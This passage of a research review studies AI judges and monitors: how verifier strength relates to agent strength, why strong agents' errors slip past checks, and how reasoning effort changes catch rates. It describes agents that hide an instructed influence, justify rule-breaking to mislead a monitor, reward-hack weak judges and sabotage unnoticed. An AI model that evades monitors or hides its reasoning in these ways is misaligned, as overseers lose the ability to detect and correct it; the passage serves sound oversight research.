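Models that were better at answering were generally better at judging. Individual models also judged better on questions they could answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 91% on questions it had answered correctly and 35% on those it had not. (F1 here measures how well a judge identifies correct answers.)

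Differences in question difficulty could produce this gap even if the judge used no knowledge. Suppose a judge can answer the easy questions but not the hard ones, and approves every answer it sees. If other models get 90% of the easy questions right but only 40% of the hard ones, the judge's verdicts will be right 90% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones.

Lin and colleagues therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the effect of whether the answer under review was correct:

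r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²)]

G records whether the judge answered the question correctly, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the other model's answer was correct. Each r on the right-hand side is an ordinary correlation between two of these variables. The researchers report the result for 33 combinations of judge and dataset. It was below 0.3 in 25 of them and never above 0.5.

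This is weaker evidence against strong judges than it may seem. Whether one model answers a question correctly is only a rough guide to the question's difficulty. The calculation also tests each judge separately, measuring whether it judges well on the same questions it answers well. It does not compare strong judges with weak ones, so it does not overturn the finding that better answerers tend to be better judges.

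The results show that knowing the answer is not enough to judge other answers reliably. All 11 judges approved too many answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. Llama 3.1 405B was more lenient than Gemma 3 4B, a model about a hundredth of its size. On MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3.1 405B had answered correctly, it scored only around 60% when judging wrong answers. These cases matter most for monitoring, because a monitor that approves a wrong answer has missed an error.

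One remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and then compare the other model's answer with its own. This raised the partial correlation between answering and judging by about 0.35 on average, but a closer link does not always mean better judging. If its own answer is wrong, the judge may reject a correct one. On MMLU-Pro, the method helped only models that could answer more than half of the questions.

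Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, found a much stronger link between answering well and judging well. They ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answers to those of a reference model, and again by how often each model agreed with GPT-4o about which of two answers was better. The rank correlation was 0.84 on one set of instructions and 0.97 on a more technical set.

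Two features of the design push these figures up. Both skills were measured against GPT-4o's judgments, so a model with similar preferences would do well on both. The researchers also discarded every comparison in which GPT-4o's verdict changed when the two answers were swapped, which removed more than half of the cases. Without this filter, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.79. A monitor must judge the unclear cases too.

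Human judgements provide a check on the first problem. Liu and colleagues compared 23 models' rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, with how well the same models predicted other people's preferences between pairs of answers. The rank correlation was still 0.81, so the link does not depend on GPT-4o. But the models ranged widely, from Gemma 2 2B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and among the ten that people rated highest, the published scores give a rank correlation of only about 0.2. Ten models are too few for a precise figure, but a developer choosing between strong models should not expect the better answerer to be the better judge.

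### When a small judge is good enough

The choice of model can matter much less when the judge has a narrow question. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) studied which abilities models lose after further training for legal or medical work. The researchers needed a judge for 14 of their 52 measures and compared ten candidates. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated highly with those of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they used GPT-4o-mini, which was cheaper.

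The judge made a series of small decisions instead of rating a whole response. It decided whether a source supported a single claim, or whether one step of reasoning followed from the step before. Fixed rules then combined these decisions into a score. This left little to interpret, so a stronger model had few chances to do better. A developer could design some monitoring tasks this way, but someone must first know which claims and steps to check, and finding the suspicious step is often the hard part of monitoring.

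The study also measured how much each model's scores changed after training. If a judge is too generous by the same amount before and after, the error cancels out. Across judges, these changes had a standard deviation of only 1.1 percentage points on average. This cancellation doesn't help a monitor, which has to reach the right verdict on each run. A monitor that is always too generous will always miss some misbehaviour. The study also compared the judges with each other rather than with human labels, so they could have made the same mistakes.

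### Best performance and consistency

Benchmarks usually measure how often a model succeeds on a single try, or whether it succeeds at least once in several. Neither figure shows whether the model will succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem, and 18 models tried every question six times.

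Consistency falls quickly when a model makes even occasional mistakes. Suppose it answers a question correctly on five of six tries, an accuracy of 83%. Any four of those tries include at least one correct answer, but only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no mistakes, so the chance that all four are correct is 33%. Kelly and colleagues applied this calculation to all four versions of each problem, with four tries at each, to get the chance that a model is right on all 16 tries.

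| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 tries | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 100% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 99.8% | 41.6% |

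GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were less than 7 percentage points apart on a single try but 29 points apart when every try had to succeed. Larger models were usually more consistent than smaller ones from the same developer. Gemini 4 Neon was among the exceptions, doing better than Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, but their margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

A model's best attempt is useful when someone can tell that it succeeded. If a model attempts a proof 16 times and a computer can check each attempt, one valid proof is enough. But nobody knows in advance which of a monitor's verdicts are right, and the monitor usually reads each run only once. Suppose 16 separate runs each contain one bad action. If misses are independent, a monitor that catches 98% of bad actions has about a 72% chance of catching all 16, while one that catches 91% has about a 22%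 chance.

Humanity's First Exam does not test monitoring, and its failure rates do not transfer directly to it. The exam uses questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Most monitors read text, and models did better on text. The nine most consistent models were right on all 16 tries for 83% to 97% of the text-only families. Image errors would matter more for monitors of agents that work from screenshots.

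On average, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model failed every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Developers could catch some of the misbehaviour a monitor only sometimes misses by running the monitor several times and flagging a case if any run marks it as suspicious. This would also cause more false alarms, and it would not help with cases the monitor always misses.

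When one of the 12 most consistent models failed on one version of a problem, it usually got the other three versions right on every try. A monitor that catches one example of a trick may therefore miss a close variant, so a developer should test it on several versions of each kind of misbehaviour.

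## Why are a strong model's failures hard to spot, even for a strong monitor?

Stronger agents make fewer mistakes, but the ones they still make are harder to detect. A monitor that did well on one agent may therefore do much worse on its successor.

### How often verifiers reject wrong answers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the same 15 models as agents and as verifiers to vary the strength of both. Fourteen were open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The 4,444 problems had known answers: 2,347 tested mathematics, 1,196 knowledge and 901 reasoning in ordinary language.

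Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and its capability was measured by its share of right answers. Each model then acted as a verifier and read up to eight answers per problem from every agent, half of them right and half wrong where possible. For each answer, it wrote an explanation and judged the answer correct or incorrect without seeing the reference answer.

The agent's strength made little difference to how verifiers treated correct answers. Most verifiers accepted more than 70% of them from any agent, and nearly all of them from the strongest agents. But in all three subject areas, nearly every verifier rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when the agent was stronger. In mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

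Problem difficulty does not explain the fall. Strong agents do fail mainly on hard problems, but the comparison used only problems that every agent had got wrong at least once. The pattern also held with two other prompts, with the much larger Qwen3-235B as the verifier, and with verifiers that reason at length before answering.

Mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys could make strong models' failures look harder to spot than they are. If a key is wrong, a strong agent's correct answer counts as an error, and a verifier that accepts it appears to have missed that error. A weak agent's answer to the same problem is more likely to be actually wrong.

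### Contradictions and coherent mistakes

One problem from the study shows how a verifier can miss a strong model's error even when it can solve the problem correctly itself. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). What is the probability that the sum is even? The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, which covers 26 of the 36 combinations, so the answer is 13/18.

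Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly, but then included the combinations it had just described as giving an odd sum and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier, pointed out the contradiction, worked out the right answer and rejected the solution.

GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2. Every later step followed correctly from that mistake, and it arrived at 25/36. The same verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted this solution and repeated the mistake in its explanation. Its other verdict showed that it could solve the problem, but here it followed GPT-4o's steps instead of working out the answer independently.

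To see whether this was typical, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for errors visible on the surface. It looked for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and answers that never reached a conclusion. It found fewer of these errors in the answers of stronger agents. But GPT-4.1-mini may have overlooked some errors in the better-written answers, just as the verifiers did, so the real decline could be smaller.

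GPT-4o's error was an omission, and models find omissions especially hard to spot. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted one error in each of a set of sound explanations of moral judgements about pictures. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then looked for the errors. Depending on the model, they caught 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details, but only 30% to 68% of omissions. The 800 human participants also did worst on omissions, catching 39% of them compared with 69% of contradictions. Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions because the reader has to think of what should have been there.

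The wording of the prompt strongly affected how many omissions a verifier caught. It caught 31% when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt described the types of error, with a false alarm rate of 20% in both cases. A prompt aimed at omissions raised the catch rate to 90%, but also the false alarm rate to 50%. So some of the difficulty comes from not knowing what to look for, and a developer can reduce it without a stronger model. However, the errors in this test were planted, and a strong agent's own omissions may be subtler.

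### Near misses and thresholds

A strong agent's errors can also get past a checker that reads no explanation. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured the share of wrong programs from each of 17 models that passed a basic set of tests, using a more thorough set to establish which programs were wrong. The share was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Across the 17 models, the rank correlation between capability and this share was 0.97.

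A test only runs the program, so persuasive writing cannot affect the result. A more likely reason that a strong model's wrong programs get past basic tests is that they work in ordinary cases and fail only in unusual ones the tests leave out. If so, a strong agent's failures are hard to spot both because its writing is coherent and because its wrong work is often nearly right.

A checker that returns a score may also miss more of a strong model's failures because its threshold is fixed. Iyengar also examined 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed more of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from Llama 3.1 8B. Iyengar then reset the threshold separately for each agent, so that 90% of its right answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 then passed more of the larger model's wrong answers, about what chance would produce. The reward models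 had scored the larger model's answers higher, whether right or wrong, but could separate its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as they could for the smaller model.

Something similar may explain part of Zhou and colleagues' result, since their verifiers also accepted more right answers from stronger agents. Suppose a verifier goes from accepting 85% of right answers to just over 99%, while the share of wrong answers it rejects falls from 68% to 17%. If scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a change of threshold alone could produce both shifts, even if the verifier is just as able to tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer whose monitor returns scores should therefore recalibrate it whenever the agent changes.

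### What this does to the final answers

A verifier can become less useful even as the answers it accepts are more often right. In a hypothetical example, two agents each attempt 1,000 tasks, and the verifier accepts every right answer. The weak agent is wrong half the time, and the verifier rejects 90% of its errors. The strong agent is wrong 10% of the time, and the verifier rejects 40% of its errors.

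| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 500 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 450 | 40 |
| Answers accepted | 550 | 960 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50 | 60 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 9.1% | 6.3% |

If e is the agent's error rate and r is the share of its errors that the verifier rejects, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is:

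e(1 − r) / (1 − er)

Checking cuts the error rate from 50% to about 9% for the weak agent, but only from 10% to about 6% for the strong agent. If the verifier rejected 90% of the strong agent's errors, as it does with the weak agent's, only 1.1% of the strong agent's accepted answers would be wrong.

The number of errors the monitor misses also rises, from 50 to 60. Someone who wants as many correct answers as possible should still prefer the strong agent, which gives 900 instead of 500. But if each undetected error could do serious harm, the upgrade is slightly worse for safety, even though the strong agent makes only a fifth as many mistakes.

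Zhou and colleagues found that checking answers can bring a weaker model's accuracy close to a stronger one's. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma 2 9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

### When a stronger verifier helps

Across all the problems in Zhou and colleagues' study, models that were better at solving were also better at verifying. How much better they were at verifying depended on a problem's difficulty, which the researchers measured by how often the 15 models solved it. On problems the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, verification improved steadily with solving ability (correlation above 0.9).

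On problems that the models solved only 10% to 30% of the time, extra verifier capability helped much less. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and in the other two areas it barely rose. Even the best verifiers often could not solve these problems. In one case, GPT-4o got 1/5 for a puzzle whose answer is 1/3, so it rejected a correct solution. On hard problems, GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in about 39% of its wrongful rejections.

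Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, yet their verification scores on those problems differed by about 10 percentage points. Some skill other than problem-solving must account for the gap, perhaps the ability to find a subtle flaw in someone else's argument.

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a filter for agents' answers. GPT-4o's advantage was small on very easy and very hard problems, and for strong agents at any level of difficulty. In these cases, filtering with either model raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points. On the language reasoning problems, both caught fewer than half of the strongest agent's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o still had slightly higher balanced accuracy because it accepted more of the correct answers.

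*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses more recent models, so it gives a better picture of what a strong verifier can do. It collected 200 solutions to recent mathematical olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps, which avoids the worry about answer keys. They graded strictly, counting any step built on an earlier mistake as wrong, so a verifier that overlooked one early mistake could go on to miss every step that depended on it.

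When the three models judged one another's steps and their own, all of them caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the weakest agent, with only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72. But the difficulty of catching a model's errors did not match its capability exactly, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch even though GPT-5 produced more entirely correct solutions.

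Here a stronger verifier helped a lot. Judging from the published scores, GPT-5 caught at least 78% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 44% and GPT-4.1 about 14%. The weakest verifiers approved almost everything. Zhou and colleagues' strongest agents were close to GPT-4o in ability or ahead of it at mathematics, which may be why GPT-4o added so little. The result fits METR's finding that it matters how capable the monitor is relative to the agent. Some researchers express this gap in Elo ratings, as in chess.

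Pandit and colleagues are somewhat optimistic because, on most problems, a model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had solved correctly. This suggests that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the agent. But that comparison sets a low bar. If 60% of the steps are right, a verifier that approves every step will also be right 60% of the time, and it can beat that by catching a single error without rejecting a correct step.

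### When the agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

A verifier that follows an agent's argument can repeat the agent's honest mistakes. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning faces a related danger, because the agent may justify breaking the rules in that reasoning.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained copies of Llama 3 8B to behave in particular ways, such as complying with harmful requests or preferring an immediate reward to a larger later one. They then gave each copy written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the models broke the principles more often and produced more motivated reasoning, in which a model argues for a conclusion it has already chosen and plays down whatever counts against it.

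The monitor, the original Llama 3 8B, judged whether each response followed the principles. It did this twice for every response, once from the final answer alone and once with the reasoning included. In all five settings, Howe and Carroll found responses that the monitor correctly flagged when it saw only the answer but approved when it also saw the reasoning. The number of these cases grew during training.

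Part of this growth is expected, because a model that breaks the principles more often gives its monitor more violations to misjudge. The count also leaves out any cases where reading the reasoning corrected a mistaken verdict, so it does not show whether access to reasoning did more harm than good. Each experiment ran only once, on about 60 test cases. Still, the paired design shows that reading the reasoning can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

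A more capable monitor mostly avoided the problem. The agent's reasoning misled Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in no more than 2 of 60 cases, however long the agent had trained. This is good evidence that capability helps, but Gemini was much stronger than the agent it was watching. It is less clear whether a frontier monitor can avoid being misled by an equally strong agent. In the Anthropic incident that Klain described, a monitor flagged far fewer of a Claude model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, so larger agents can cause the problem too.

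Howe and Carroll point out that the problem would remain if developers tried to save money by having a small monitor read everything and pass suspicious cases to a larger one. A small monitor convinced by the monitored model's reasoning would have no grounds to pass the case on.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the agent is not trying to deceive it. The reasoning may accurately record how the agent reached its decision and still be slanted. A developer therefore cannot rely on measures of how readable or honest the reasoning is, and has to test how much misbehaviour the monitor catches.

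### Why less information can be better

A monitor can also do worse because it has more to read. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (Arike et al., 2026) tested this in three environments where agents had to carry out sabotage without alerting a monitor. Monitors often performed better when they saw less of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the researchers call the "less-is-more effect".

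A two-stage monitor builds on this finding. One model picks out the relevant parts of the agent's record, and another scores only those excerpts. In coding tasks with GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor, this method caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the next-best method. In other settings, it was the best method or competitive with the alternatives.

Filtering helped more when the monitor had longer reasoning to score. This fits the idea that irrelevant material distracts the monitor. But longer reasoning also leaves more room for justification, and selecting excerpts could remove that as well.

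### When reading the reasoning helps

In other tests, including METR's and OpenAI's, monitors detected clearly more when they could read the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined open-weight reasoning models given misleading hints. A monitor reading only their final answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

METR's test and Howe and Carroll's test differ partly in where the evidence was. In METR's test, an action could look innocent until the reasoning revealed its purpose. In Howe and Carroll's test, the final answer was often enough to show that the model had broken its principles, and the reasoning added little except excuses. Reading the reasoning should help most when it contains evidence that the actions lack and the monitor is strong enough to question it.

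A developer who does not know which situation applies could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and look more closely at anything either version flags. This would take more compute and produce more false alarms, but an excuse in the reasoning could no longer cancel a warning based on the actions.

Reasoning is also more revealing when the agent is following an instruction. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven reasoning models tasks that included an irrelevant detail, such as a remark that an airline had been criticised for its labour practices. In one version, the detail was a passing remark or an unmentioned pattern. In the other, the prompt told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. A monitor based on GPT-5 was told which detail to look for and read the model's reasoning.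 The table shows how often it detected the influence when the detail had changed the model's behaviour.

| Task | Told to act on the detail and hide it | Given the detail without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 62% | 16% |
| Rating essays, job candidates and other material | 68% | 57% |
| Answering hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | about 19% |
| Choosing a software library for a coding task | 94% | 93% |

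Models that were trying to hide an instruction often mentioned it in their reasoning anyway. Without an instruction, the detail could change a model's choice without the model mentioning it. In the coding task, however, the models usually discussed the detail openly. On the multiple-choice questions, Grok 3 Mini accounted for much of the detection. The monitor caught 75% of its cases but an average of only 5% for the other six models.

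Many tests of monitors, including METR's, tell the agent to carry out a hidden task, so their catch rates may overstate how well monitors catch misbehaviour that nobody asked for. Instructions that a developer might add for good reasons can make such misbehaviour even harder to catch. When Duzan and Stickland told the models to focus on practical factors in the everyday choices, detection fell from 16% to 5%, although the irrelevant details still changed the models' choices almost as often.

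Detection improved when a detail could influence a model only if the model reasoned about it in writing. Duzan and Stickland replaced some of the details in the everyday choices with chains of facts that the model had to connect before it could act on them. The monitor detected 51% of the changed choices, up from 12% when the same details were stated directly. Six links were enough to make most of the models write out the steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 needed 15, because they could connect shorter chains without writing anything down. If this ability keeps growing, less of what drives a strong agent's behaviour will appear in its written reasoning.

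## Does letting the monitor reason for longer help or hurt?

A monitor can write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. On most judging tasks, this helps or makes little difference. It most clearly hurts when the monitor is allowed very few false alarms, where the same model can catch less if it reasons first than if it gives its verdict directly.

To measure the effect of reasoning, some researchers compare a reasoning model with one of the same family and size that answers directly. Others run one model at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it writes before answering. Comparing a newer release with an older one is less informative because the developer may also have changed the training data and safety training. A regression is a case where the newer or longer-reasoning version monitors worse.

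### Siblings with and without reasoning

In AutoMonitor-Bench, the thinking version of Qwen3-4B missed far less misbehaviour than the version that answers directly. But Yang and colleagues found almost no difference in miss rate between DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-v3.1. The thinking version of Qwen may have missed less partly because it flags behaviour more readily.

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison. They used Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off to pick the better of two answers, a task where guessing would be right half the time. With reasoning off, the judge still wrote a short explanation, so the comparison is between a little reasoning and a lot. The last row of the table compares Llama 3.1 8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from the Llama family.

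| Judge | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Tokens used, compared with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its reasoning sibling | 67.3% | 79.9% | 4 times |

Reasoning improved the 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge much more than doubling its size did, but the gains were mostly in mathematics and coding. They were small on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes reasoning made the judge worse. For a monitor, checking whether code does what the agent reported is like judging a coding answer, while deciding whether an action broke a safety policy is more like the tasks where reasoning added little.

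One mathematics problem depended on how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The count is 8, because 49 contributes two sevens. One of the two answers missed the extra seven. With reasoning off, the judge preferred that answer because its explanation was more detailed. With reasoning on, the judge did the calculation and chose the right answer.

Since reasoning doesn't always help, Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to decide when the judges should use it. With this program, the Llama pair reached 80.9% accuracy using 2.9 times as much compute as never reasoning. Always reasoning was slightly less accurate and used 4.1 times as much. The judges could not make this choice themselves. When asked whether a case needed careful reasoning, the Qwen models answered yes more than 99% of the time.

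*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also found that reasoning helped, in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Models that answered directly generally did worse, even when the researchers gave them worked examples, a scoring guide or a reference answer. The reasoning judges were about 6% more consistent in tests for bias, such as swapping the order of the answers.

### When false alarms must be rare

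Average accuracy can hide a serious weakness. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on deciding whether a text was unsafe, or whether an answer made claims its source documents did not support. It ran each model with reasoning on and off, and used the probability the model gave to the "unsafe" or "unsupported" verdict as a suspicion score.

Reasoning usually raised both accuracy and AUC. But when the researchers turned it on for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained to detect unsafe text, the share of unsafe texts it caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 40.0% to 13.8%. At its default threshold, the reasoning version caught 77% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15% of safe ones.

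The cause seems to be overconfidence. With reasoning on, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and the scores for mistakes were often as extreme as those for correct verdicts. With reasoning off, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and mistakes tended to have less extreme scores. If a monitor gives some safe texts scores near 1, raising the threshold enough to pass them also lets most unsafe texts through.

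Chegini and colleagues tracked the score as the model reasoned. In one case, the probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. The average score across all false alarms also rose, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers selected cases that ended with a high score. The spread of scores across all texts is better evidence that reasoning pushes scores to extremes.

Training greatly widened the gap between the Llama model's catch rates with reasoning off and on. At a 1% false alarm rate, it raised the catch rate by about 8 points with reasoning off and lowered it by about 16 points with reasoning on, which implies that the gap was only about 2 points before training. But training can't be the whole explanation, because QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that the researchers did not train further, caught 30.6% with reasoning off and only 16.8% with it on.

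The effect of reasoning also depends on how the monitor produces its score. When QwQ-32B stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, reasoning raised its catch rate from 10.0% to 15.5%. METR's monitors also output a stated score, so reasoning may not harm them. But stated scores take few distinct values, which makes it hard to set a threshold that flags exactly 1% of good cases. On several datasets, QwQ-32B's stated scores caught no bad cases at that rate.

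There were also exceptions where reasoning helped. On questions about COVID-19 research, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, at the same 1% false alarm rate. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised the share caught to 79.2%. Across the datasets that tested for unsupported answers, the average generally matched or beat the better of the two modes, so a developer who can run both modes doesn't have to choose between them.

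A simpler remedy is to tell the monitor to flag a text only if it is at least 90% certain. When QwQ-32B reasoned before answering, this instruction raised its catch rate on one collection of user messages from 21.5% to 40.1%. Reasoning still did worse overall than answering directly.

Reasoning does less harm when an operator can accept more false alarms. At the 5% false-alarm rate that METR used, the Llama model caught 46.0% with reasoning on, over three times as many as at 1%. But monitors in large deployments read so many harmless transcripts that operators may need to keep the false-alarm rate in the low range where reasoning did worst. Chegini and colleagues tested open models on safety and source-checking datasets, so the effect could be larger or smaller for frontier monitors reading long agent transcripts.

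### More effort from the same model

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* examined a weak monitor watching a strong agent, the case that matters most for oversight. The monitor's detection improved when it had more compute for reasoning. Detection improved faster with added compute when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning, perhaps because it had more evidence to consider. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies also made the agent easier to monitor.

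Agents that wrote longer reasoning were usually easier to monitor. A smaller agent at high reasoning effort could be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger one, but it cost more to run. A developer could therefore improve oversight by raising the agent's reasoning effort as well as the monitor's.

Other tests of effort use judges instead of monitors, with uneven results. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) measured how often a judge agreed with the reference verdict on whether a proof should pass. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) had several models classify answers as accurate or not. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a checker looked for facts missing from clinical notes.

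| Task and measure | Judge | Less effort | More effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs, agreement on passing | GPT-OSS-120B | 72% | 84% |
| Proofs, agreement on passing | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy of answers, share judged correctly | several models, pooled | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Missing facts, catch rate at 9.4% false alarms | two-stage checker | 31.2% | 25.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B improved a lot with reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve when it wrote about four times as much as it did at its default setting, which raised the cost of grading 200 proofs from $7 to $29. Ten of its verdicts changed, but the changes cancelled out. Gemini already used about 2,400 tokens of reasoning per proof by default, so it may have been past the point where more would help.

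The fall in the clinical test is too small to count as a regression, because the test used only 38 pairs of notes and a few different verdicts could account for it. Another checker in the same study needed reasoning to use all of its labels. It could mark each fact as fully present, partly present or absent, but with no reasoning effort it never chose "partly present" in 150 verdicts. In a small follow-up at medium effort, it did. Reasoning made this checker's judgements finer, whereas in Chegini and colleagues' tests it pushed scores to extremes.

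*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) compares model judges with people in evaluating agents that operate a computer. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.0% at identifying which subgoals an agent was pursuing, compared with 98.4% for people, and came within 3.3 points of people at judging whether the agent had completed them. Raising a smaller judge's effort often gave better results than using a larger judge at low effort, and cost less.

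But with more effort, judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, generally became worse at deciding whether a subgoal was feasible. They increasingly called infeasible subgoals feasible. More effort can therefore help with one part of a monitor's job and hurt another, and a single overall score could hide the regression.

Low reasoning effort can also make a judge easier to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained judges to imitate a reference model's reasoning at low, medium or high effort. They then used the judges' scores to train other models, which can adapt to a judge's weaknesses in a way that a fixed set of answers cannot. Models trained with the low-effort judge soon earned high scores from it but showed worse reward hacking. Those trained with the high-effort judge performed best on average.

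Comparing long and short reasoning at a single setting can be misleading. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, found that GPT-OSS models did better at high reasoning effort, even though they wrote more on the questions they got wrong. Hard questions probably cause both the long reasoning and the mistakes. In *ELAIPBench* (2025), which tests understanding of AI research papers, the model with the longest reasoning was the least accurate of those compared, but the models also differed in many other ways. Neither result shows that a monitor would do better if it reasoned for less time.

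There is little direct evidence that newer releases monitor worse. GLM-4.7 has a higher miss rate than GLM-4.6 in AutoMonitor-Bench, for example, but this may reflect only a change in threshold.

### Charitable readings and wrong solutions

One proposed explanation for why longer reasoning might hurt is that it can lead a monitor to interpret behavior more charitably. *OSWorld-Pro* found that judges became more optimistic about whether tasks were possible as they reasoned for longer, which is consistent with this explanation. But the evidence is indirect, because optimism about whether a task is possible is different from excusing misconduct.

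Other evidence points against a general drift towards leniency. The published figures in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* imply that the judges made about 431 lenient errors at both low and default effort, while harsh errors fell from about 213 to 192. In Chegini and colleagues' tests, reasoning also made models more certain that harmless texts were unsafe. Longer reasoning can evidently reinforce harsh errors as well as lenient ones.

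Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly resisted the agent's excuses in Howe and Carroll's test. It was more capable than the small monitor and could also reason before answering, so the comparison does not show which difference explains its resistance.

A judge may also solve the task itself instead of checking the given work. This helps when the judge's solution is right, as in the problem about sevens, but it can hurt when the judge lacks the knowledge to solve the task. One of Zhang and colleagues' cases asked about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The judge chose the better response with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it settled on its own answer, marked down the better response for choosing a different option, and chose the worse response.

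Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to reasoning that brings in irrelevant considerations. This case would be explained just as well if the judge had relied on its own wrong solution. Judges' reliance on their own solutions would also help explain why gains were largest in mathematics and coding, where a judge can often work out the answer step by step, and smallest in knowledge, where more thinking cannot supply a missing fact. Selected cases can illustrate this explanation but cannot test it. A test would have the same judge work out its own answer in some runs and only check the given steps in others.

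### Deferring to a supplied answer

A monitor may also rely on an answer that someone else gives it. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, though they did not vary how long the monitors reasoned. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions. Physicists reviewed most of them, two AI models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step.

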